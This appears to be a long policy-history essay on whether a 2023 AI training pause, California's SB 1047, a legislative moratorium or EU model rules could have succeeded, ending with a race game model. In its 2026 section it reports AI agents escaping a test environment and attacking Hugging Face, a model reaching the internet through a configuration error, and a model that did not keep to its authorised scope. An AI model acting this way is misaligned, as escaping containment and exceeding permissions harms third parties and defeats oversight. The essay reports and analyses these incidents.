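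Altman gave one good reason to think the promise would leave out important safety problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety problems the letter didn't mention. For instance, the day after the letter's date, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT look things up online and use other companies' services. Altman may also have had reasons he didn't give. A public promise that outsiders could check would have limited his options if Google moved faster than expected, and it would have made the next such demand harder to refuse.

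Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a podcast interview at the end of March that he did not see how companies could make a pause work without governments. Google had more to lose than OpenAI. On 20 April it merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and on 10 May Pichai announced that Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, was already in training.

Anthropic's leaders did not sign the letter either. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document in which the company told investors that it would spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic also predicted in the document that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Companies exaggerate to investors, but a pause would have conflicted with the plan Anthropic was presenting to them.

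Setting the threshold at GPT-4 made agreement harder because it gave the companies trailing OpenAI the strongest reason to refuse. Google and Anthropic could have caught up with OpenAI during the pause but not overtaken it, while OpenAI would have kept the best product on the market for another six months without having to train anything.

### Which companies could have trained such a system

Perhaps ten companies could have paid for a training run on GPT-4's scale, but to carry one out within six months, a company also needed thousands of chips already installed and staff who had done something similar before. In the spring of 2023, only OpenAI, Google and possibly Anthropic and Meta met those conditions.

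Each of these companies could have stopped its own training by not scheduling new runs. Checking that the others had stopped would have taken more work. OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres and Anthropic rented computers from Google, so Microsoft and Google could have used their billing records to report on whether the two companies were training. Google owned its machines and would have needed an outside inspector, as would Meta. Invoices and electricity bills might have been enough to verify a pause of only six months.

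American competition law was also an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint promise not to build better models could be seen as one. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an arrangement, but such a review can take months. This was a soft constraint, since companies have obtained such assurances for other joint projects. The companies could have reduced the legal risk by announcing pauses simultaneously without any agreement, but there would have been less assurance that anyone would keep to them.

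A worldwide pause was not feasible because, as with a treaty limit, nobody could yet verify compliance in China. But the Chinese laboratories were some way behind, so a pause without them might have lasted six months before anyone in China trained a model larger than GPT-4.

### What six months would have changed

GPT-4 led for about a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. By late September 2023, six months after the letter, no company had released a better model. If the aim of a pause was to keep more powerful models from the public until then, that happened without one.

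The index is based on release dates, however, and the organisers wanted to pause training. GPT-4 had existed for seven months before it appeared in any public ranking. A pause in 2023 would mainly have affected models released in 2024, and the delay would have depended on when each company had planned to start training. A training run under way on 22 March would have been delayed by six months, one planned for late June by three months, and one planned for October not at all.

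Suppose the model that ended GPT-4's lead in spring 2024 took three months to train and five to test. Its developer would have started in about July 2023, and a pause until late September would have delayed the model by two to three months. GPT-4 would have led for about fourteen or fifteen months instead of twelve. This estimate may be too high, because the company could have kept buying chips and improving its methods during the pause, then trained faster or on a larger scale.

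By Altman's account, OpenAI would have lost nothing by pausing. Google would probably have lost the most, though it has not said when it began training the largest version of Gemini.

A delay of a few months could still have been worthwhile if the companies had used it well. The organisers hoped it would produce shared safety protocols with independent audits. On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months would have ended, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which it promised to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December. So the laboratories could write safety protocols without pausing, which reduces the benefit that can be attributed to a pause.

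Each company, though, wrote and judged its own document. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it was still making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. This could be read as a sign of what the world lost by not pausing in 2023, but six months seems unlikely to have been enough to produce shared standards when the same companies failed to do so in three and a half years. For most of that time they were unwilling to be bound, and a pause would have done little to change that.

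### What the laboratories had already held back

By March 2023, both OpenAI and Anthropic had some practice in restraint. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-4, but published only a weak version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages, looked for misuse, and published the full model that November. By then, two Brown University graduates had put a copy of similar size online.

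Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, Anthropic said it had begun to offer Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In all these cases, including the seven months between GPT-4's training and its release, the company delayed a release but kept training. A company that delays a release sacrifices much less than one that stops training, because it can keep improving the finished model and start on the next one, while a company that stops training loses ground every week that its rivals continue. The GPT-2 and Claude delays also ended when other people's models made them look pointless. These delays are good evidence that executives in 2023 regarded holding back as a normal option, but weak evidence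 that they would have stopped training.

OpenAI had made one written promise that covered more than releases. In its charter of April 2018, it committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does.

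The company had even considered something close to the letter's proposal. In February 2023, it wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast their use of compute grows. The letter's organisers quoted this passage and replied that this point had come. Altman knew of the idea but evidently disagreed about the timing.

### Whether a board could have enforced caution

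A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023 and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November, four of its members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four left the board.

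The participants did not describe Altman's removal as a failed attempt by the board to slow AI down, though people often tell it that way. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for less than three days before Altman returned, wrote that the directors had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, said in May 2024 that he had withheld information and in some cases lied to the board, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had led to the removal, not concern about safety or the pace of development.

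These accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute, and WilmerHale was working for a company that Altman ran. But Toner had no reason to protect him, and she agrees with the others on the main point. Her account did involve safety indirectly, since she also said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. If so, the board could hardly have ordered more precautions, because it didn't know which ones the company was already taking.

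The episode shows how little power the board had when the staff and the main investor opposed it, since Altman's removal lasted only five days. It was not an attempt at a pause, and it is somewhat weak evidence of how one would have fared, because the directors barely explained themselves and many employees were waiting for a sale of their shares that Altman's departure put at risk. A board that ordered a six-month halt and gave its reasons might have met less resistance.

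The same events suggest that a pause would have been fairly safe for Altman. Employees who were ready to resign for him in November would probably have accepted a delay he recommended in April, particularly one that cancelled no work in progress. The decision at OpenAI therefore depended largely on Altman, who had considered the demand and declined it.

### The pauses of 2026

For three years after the letter, people discussing this question had to rely on this kind of indirect evidence, until the laboratories began to stop some of their training.

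| Date | Company | What it held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | An attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | About 11 days | A model gained limited internet access |
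| September 2026 | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not announced | Internal tests, according to the press |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

In July, agents based on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) stressed that only some aspects of training had stopped. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August, when some smaller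 experimental runs were still on hold.

The pause in September was broader but shorter. It came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, and said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

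The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This was a decision about a release, like those on GPT-2 and Claude, and is the least surprising item in the table.

Anthropic's delay is the closest to what the letter's organisers had in mind, since it applies to pretraining. In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei insisted that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. It also reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security was still unsatisfactory in January.

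Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company went on releasing products, and had just listed its shares on the stock exchange. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. But Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic did move something, and also provides the best evidence of a delay. Anthropic had told investors in a filing of 26 October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a company that lies in such a filing can face lawsuits and penalties.

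These delays came in the same year that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer committed it to stop unilaterally when its safeguards were inadequate. According to press accounts, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is no public record of Anthropic halting training under the old promise, but it delayed its largest training run nine months after dropping that promise. A historian who judged the company's willingness to stop by its written policy would have wrongly expected the delay to come before the change.

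### How much 2026 says about 2023

People who think a pause was possible can now cite actual cases. OpenAI has since stopped training twice in one summer and autumn without waiting for anybody, although a common excuse in 2023 was that no company could stop while its rivals went on. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI later wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but as of early December 2026 it was still a leading laboratory and Altman still ran it.

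Amodei made a similar admission in the same essay in which he called a pause infeasible, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He must therefore think that his own company can stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi takes him to be objecting to a halt by the United States, or by Anthropic alone, that China doesn't join. If Zvi is right, "infeasible" probably means that such a halt would not keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, which is an objection to the usefulness of the pause rather than a claim that Anthropic is unable to stop.

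However, the pauses were short and partial. OpenAI's two halts add up to 25 days, about a seventh of the 184 days that the letter's organisers wanted, and some training continued during the first. Anthropic's six weeks would be less than a quarter. We can't tell from these cases whether a company would continue a pause into the fifth month if its engineers were restless and a competitor had just announced something better.

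OpenAI's halts also followed incidents. It had evidence that its own systems were attacking other people's computers, and it had to stop to repair the fault. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said that the Hugging Face attack had set off a broader change in how laboratories thought about scaling safely. In March 2023, GPT-4 could write a convincing phishing email, but nobody had caught it breaking into a company, so an executive who stopped training then would have had to justify the decision with a forecast.

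Anthropic's delay is an exception if one believes Amodei's statement that no incident at his company caused it. But it came four months after the Hugging Face attack and after Anthropic had reported intrusions by its own models. His employees, customers and investors had all read about these, so he could act "proactively" in a climate that other people's incidents had created.

Employees' public positions changed too. In 2023, The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the notable signatories of the pause letter. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The comparison is rough because the later letter was easier to sign, since it asked the government to support tools for a slowdown and did not ask anyone to stop. It is also uncertain what prompted the later letter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*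 says that the July incidents did, whereas Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that they informed a debate the letter had already started. To decide between these accounts, a researcher would need to know when the signatories drafted the text and when each of them learned of the attack.

Of the measures that might have been adopted earlier, a joint pause gets the least support from the events of 2026. Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement to slow down existed in August. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Nearly three months later, they still had not paused together. If companies that had suffered real incidents, and whose leaders said they wanted to slow down, could not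 arrange a joint pause in that time, it is hard to believe that they could have done so in the spring of 2023 with only an open letter to prompt them.

A defender of the 2023 pause has one good reply to this, which is that pausing would have been easier then in some respects. Much less money was at stake. Anthropic had only just begun to sell its chatbot in early 2023, whereas it raised $81.3 billion when it later listed its shares. Fewer companies could train a frontier model in 2023, and one of the main ones had nothing to cancel. The failure to coordinate in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that coordination was impossible earlier. But executives did not see 2023 as the easier year, because they thought they were at the start of a race and that the next two or three years would settle who won it.

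### The verdict

The percentages below are judgements, and the feasibility figures assume that the people named had seriously tried.

| Measure, April–October 2023 | Objective conditions | Contemporary perceptions | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains nothing larger than GPT-4 | Possible (about 99% confidence) | Considered and rejected (95%) | About an 85% chance of lasting six months if Altman had promised it |
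| The leading American and British laboratories stop together, with outside checks | Possible (75%) | Considered and rejected, mostly without much study (85%) | About a 5% chance if one of their leaders had tried to arrange it |
| Every capable laboratory in the world stops, verifiably | Not possible that spring (85%) | Considered and rejected as unworkable (80%) | Below 1% |

The estimate for the joint pause depends mostly on Google. If Google had a one-in-six chance of halting Gemini, the chance of a joint pause was at most one in six, and Anthropic and Meta would have had to agree as well. Private records could change the estimate more than further argument could. For example, there would be good reason to raise it if an email from April 2023 showed Google's leaders discussing a delay to Gemini and asking what OpenAI would do in return.

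None of the three versions of a pause came close to happening. OpenAI's was the closest, because Altman could have made the promise in one sentence, but there is no sign that he was tempted. It would also have achieved the least, since OpenAI had not planned to start the training run it would have promised to forgo. A joint pause would have delayed the models of 2024 by zero to six months, and most likely by two or three months for the model that overtook GPT-4.

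Each leader could have stopped training at their own company, though none could have brought about the pause that the organisers asked for alone. Critics should be arguing about the leaders' reasons for continuing.

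## Could governments have acted earlier?

The head of a laboratory can stop only their own company, whereas a government can bind every company in its territory. SB 1047, written by California state senator Scott Wiener, came closer than any other American safety bill to doing so for the largest AI models. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

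### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that compute, so the law would have covered few models, if any, when the bill was vetoed. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year. The $100 million floor would have risen only with inflation, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model trained for less.

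A developer had duties at three stages:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan with only the sensitive passages removed.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
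- Afterwards, it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from January 2026, pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year.

Data centres would have had to identify customers who rented enough compute to train such a model. A limit on training in 2023 would have needed this tool, among others. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

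A California State Assembly committee analysis called these requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If developers were in fact following such procedures, they could have complied with the law without much difficulty, but it would have changed less than its supporters hoped.

### How close the bill came

Support for the bill shrank as its opponents organised. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August, the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9.

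The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate (CalMatters, 2024). The bill had passed with three more votes than that in the Senate but six fewer in the Assembly. Even with six more Assembly votes, an override would have been very unlikely. Of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year, 170 had passed both houses with enough votes to override him, and the legislature had not attempted an override since 1979.

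The Los Angeles Times' *The governor’s all-powerful veto* (2021) counted 8,710 vetoes over four decades without a successful override. This record shows more about how seldom legislators attempt overrides than about what a determined majority could do. One reason not to try is that an angry governor can veto their other bills. A political scientist told CalMatters that some legislators are also happy to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. If that was true of SB 1047, some of the 48 Assembly members who voted for it supported it less than their votes suggest.

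The decision was therefore Newsom's, and both sides lobbied him hard. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, though that total covered dozens of other policies as well as this bill. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a letter in which OpenAI warned Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports that eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that methods for managing AI risk were still in their infancy and that the bill neglected existing harms such as deepfakes. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a confidant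 of Newsom's as a lobbyist.

But the industry was divided. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic eventually did too, after Wiener took up its suggestions. Hinton, Bengio and many Hollywood actors also asked Newsom to sign it.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and said that the state might have to act alone. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and compute instead of by the risks of their use. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

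On 29 September 2025, exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Either he had changed his mind about compute thresholds or this objection had not been decisive. The second seems more likely, because the two bills differ mainly in the parts that companies had fought hardest, such as liability and shutdown.

Newsom may really have been undecided. Days before the veto, according to the Los Angeles Times, he said of such bills that "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He said this before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight can't have affected it. If we take him literally, a very small change, a different last call, might have led him to sign. But a governor has good reason to look undecided while both sides are courting him, and a different call would not have changed the influence of donors and members of Congress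 or the state's dependence on technology companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed about 84% of the bills that reached him in 2024, including 17 on AI and one on children's social media that technology companies opposed. But few of those bills are likely to have faced opponents as powerful as SB 1047's. A reasonable estimate is that SB 1047 had a 30% chance of becoming law when it reached his desk, which is high enough to call it a near miss.

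### Whether the law would have lasted and what it would have changed

SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025, and the law would then have had to survive challenges in the courts and Congress. The bill gave way to any conflicting federal law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. State laws were less safe than that margin suggests, because the plan's backers were negotiating a compromise until the last minute. With SB 1047 in force, companies would also have had more reason to lobby for the plan. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

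SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it had fewer opponents than SB 1047. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it might have had a 75% chance of surviving until the end of 2026. Given a 30% chance of becoming law, its chance of both becoming law and lasting that long was about 22% (0.30 × 0.75).

Contrary to one version of the claim about SB 1047, the bill probably would not have made any developer hold back a model that it released in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, both with extra safeguards because the companies could not rule out that the systems would help someone make a biological weapon. Under the bill, the test would have been whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and both companies had already decided that it wasn't. The attorney general could have disagreed, but he would have needed evidence that his office was poorly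 equipped to produce.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case because it is much closer to what the bill's supporters feared. OpenAI's agents broke out during a security evaluation. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk covered releases and most other uses but exempted "training or reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could still have run the test. The duties that began before training would have applied, including a general duty to take reasonable care, and audits would have started in January 2026. An auditor who examined the test environments might have found the weakness. But OpenAI would have written much of the safety plan that the auditor was checking, and it may not have thought of this danger. The audits would perhaps have had a one-in-five chance of preventing the attack.

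### Whether the veto delayed, weakened or enabled later laws

SB 53 keeps the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It drops the duty to be able to shut a model down, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes a draft that still required annual audits, but the final law requires none. Legislators also cut the maximum fine for the worst incidents from $10 million in the original draft to $1 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

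The veto delayed the duties common to both bills by one year. Little was lost, because most leading developers published safety plans during that year anyway. The loss of SB 1047's audits mattered more. Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026, about eight months after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

The veto also weakened the law in New York. Legislators there passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it to be closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. If SB 1047 had already been law in California, the industry's request to match California would have led to a stricter law in New York.

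The argument that the veto enabled SB 53 rests on the group of experts Newsom convened when he rejected SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says that the group helped lay the groundwork for the new law. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening it in a statement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), but this is weak evidence because Newsom signed Wiener's bill that day. The group probably did make SB 53 easier to sign. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would not have needed SB 53, so the group's work suggests only that the veto did less damage than it first appeared to, not that it helped.

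Observers in 2024 did not foresee any of this. Transformer called SB 1047 the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term. MultiState (2025) had predicted that states would focus on consumer protection in 2025, but reported that the previous year's biggest defeat had instead "made a spectacular comeback". Anyone who judged the veto by what well-informed people expected at the time would have overestimated the harm it did.

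### A moratorium in 2023

A legal halt to training above GPT-4's level was a much larger request than SB 1047. Senators discussed the idea on 16 May 2023, when a Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable models, and repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, was worried about AI and wanted to regulate it, but he dismissed a moratorium, saying the rest of the world would not wait. That September, he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law.

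No legislature seems to have considered a bill to halt large training runs that year. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter by asking for an international summit. The nearest thing to a government-imposed pause was in Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. The authority needed no new law, which shows how quickly a regulator can act with existing powers. But it could use those powers only to stop a product in Italy, not to stop OpenAI's training.

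Supporters of a moratorium point to polls from that spring. Their results depended somewhat on the wording:

| Pollster, 2023 | What it asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, in several wordings | 58–61% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities | Whether they supported a pause on large-scale AI systems, in a more neutral wording | 51% in favour, 25% against |
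| YouGov | Which threats to humanity's survival concerned them | AI 46%, pandemics 52%, nuclear weapons 66% |
| Rethink Priorities | What was most likely to cause human extinction | AI 4% |

One YouGov question first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for a pause because of profound risks. Many respondents had probably never thought about a pause, and this introduction gave them only a reason to support one. A majority still supported a pause when Rethink Priorities asked more neutrally, so the support was real, though shallow.

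Judging by the 4%, few people would have changed their vote over AI. A campaigner could object that politicians are afraid to cut Medicare, even though hardly anyone names it as the country's main problem either. But tens of millions of people receive Medicare and would notice a cut within weeks, whereas nobody in 2023 would have noticed that a model had never been trained.

A moratorium in California or in Congress had less than a 1% chance of becoming law in 2023. Even SB 1047, which would have let every company keep training, failed in California a year and a half after the letter. PauseAI argues that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough, because other countries are well behind. A state ban might have reached most of the leading American developers.

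### The executive order that did not last

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to the government and share the results of safety tests. SB 1047 later used the same threshold. Biden did not need a vote in Congress, where Republicans controlled the House.

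For the same reason, Trump needed no vote to revoke the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation was foreseeable. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and in December Leicht wrote that it was in danger because its supporters had failed to protect it from party politics. As early as October 2023, an observer who gave each party an equal chance of winning the next election, and who expected a Republican president to undo Biden's orders, would have given this one about a 50% chance of surviving beyond January 2025. A statute would have been much harder to undo, but there was no majority for one.

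The order is also evidence that the government could have acted sooner, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which was already 73 years old. A president could have used the act to demand reports on large training runs in 2022 or even 2019, with a lower threshold. In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper urging governments to track AI progress systematically. But there is no sign that anybody with the power to order such reports considered doing so before ChatGPT. Of all the measures discussed here, this one best fits the category "possible, but nobody thought of it", at least for the White House.

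A reporting order in October 2022 would have cost little, and few companies would have had reason to fight it. The order alone would not have made any model safer, but officials would have learned of GPT-4 months before the public did. By March 2023 they would also have had some practice in checking what developers told them, and a pause would have required such checks.

### Europe's near miss in the other direction

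The EU adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI models like GPT-4, but they could easily have been dropped. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

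France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to be able to block the law. A law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states can block it if they represent more than 35% of the population, and these three had about 47%.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after three days of talks. Developers of all general-purpose models would have to disclose some information, and models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would also have to undergo risk assessments and safety tests. The threshold was high enough to exempt most European developers from these additional requirements. Member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

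The result was less secure than the unanimous vote suggests. With one more ally, the three governments could have insisted on voluntary codes or let the talks run into the European election of June 2024. The binding rules had perhaps a 30% chance of being dropped from the law, the same as SB 1047's chance of passing, so anyone who says California nearly got its law should also accept that Europe nearly lost these rules.

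Europe might not have avoided the fight by writing rules for general-purpose models in 2021. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that when AI became a prominent political issue, decisions moved from technical advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust compromises made earlier under other priorities. They might have reopened an existing chapter on these models as readily as they disputed adding one.

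### Whether advocates acted too early

Leicht concludes from these episodes that safety advocates spent their first policy window on rules that were not yet politically viable. Such rules impose burdens at once, but their benefit is preventing later harm, so nobody's life visibly improves. Advocates therefore had to describe the dangers vividly. Some officials came to believe that AI would soon help people make pathogens, and when early tests suggested that the danger was still limited, the advocates lost credibility. Leicht prefers founding expert bodies, and the history of the American AI Safety Institute partly supports him. It outlived Biden's order, though the Trump administration renamed it and narrowed its purpose.

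Leicht extends the argument to treaties by comparing them to naval arms control. After the First World War, the naval powers kept building battleships for four years, although everyone could see what the race was costing. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. Leicht says good arguments had been available all along and only the incentives changed. He expects agreements on AI to come about the same way, as narrow responses to something that has already gone wrong, and advises people to have short, workable proposals ready.

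Naval history supports more of Leicht's argument than he mentions. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, proposed a pause in battleship building to Germany in 1912 and again in 1913, without success. At the Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened with a list of ships for each country to scrap, the kind of prepared proposal Leicht recommends. But the First World War took place between Churchill's offers and Hughes's list, which suggests that advocates who wait for incentives to change may be waiting for the disaster they wanted to prevent.

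Whether to wait depends on how likely a later opportunity is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocates have a 20% chance of winning a binding law now. At a later opportunity, they would have a 50% chance if they had waited, but only a 30% chance if they had already tried and failed, because the opposition would have organised. Let q be the chance that another opportunity comes before it is too late. Waiting succeeds with probability 0.5q, and trying now succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3q. Waiting is better only if q is above about 77%. People who fear that AI could become dangerous suddenly would put q well below that.

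Events since 2024 have supported Leicht's critics more than he expected. He predicted that the opponents of SB 1047 would be more effective next time. They did get the audits and most of the liability removed from SB 53, but the bill passed within a year. The incidents of July 2026 then created another opportunity to regulate, so the early attempt did not prevent later ones. It is still unclear whether these opportunities came in time, because the models that legislators now have to regulate are far more capable than those of 2023.

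### A model in which stopping pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual argument against a treaty, which is that each country gains by racing whatever its rival does. It models two states that are trying to build superintelligence. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its mathematics is simple enough to check.

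Each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival who stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if losing is as good as winning. If anyone loses control of the AI, both states suffer a loss of C. A state that races and wins has a probability s of keeping control, which the paper sets at 85%, while a state that pauses has no risk of losing control. Racing also gives a state a better chance of winning, an advantage of size B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the race is. P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

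If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equally matched states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. If both states think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, they race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, and diplomacy can decide the outcome. If one state is ahead, with a 90% chance of winning, and C is 2, the leader should pause whatever happens, while the laggard should race.

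The model shows that racing is not always the selfish choice, which is a useful correction. It is less useful for judging whether a moratorium was feasible at any particular date, partly because a state that pauses in the model can still win. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but without risk. A real moratorium would leave both without it. Suppose this stalemate is worth 0.5 to each state, and a state racing against a rival that has truly stopped is certain to win. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and pausing is better only if C is at least 2.3, compared with 1.6 in the original model.

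The 15% risk estimate matters even more. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but a treaty depends on what heads of government believe. If a president thinks the risk is 1% and that racing brings the same advantage as before, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 38. He could agree that losing control would be twenty times as bad as winning is good and still prefer to race.

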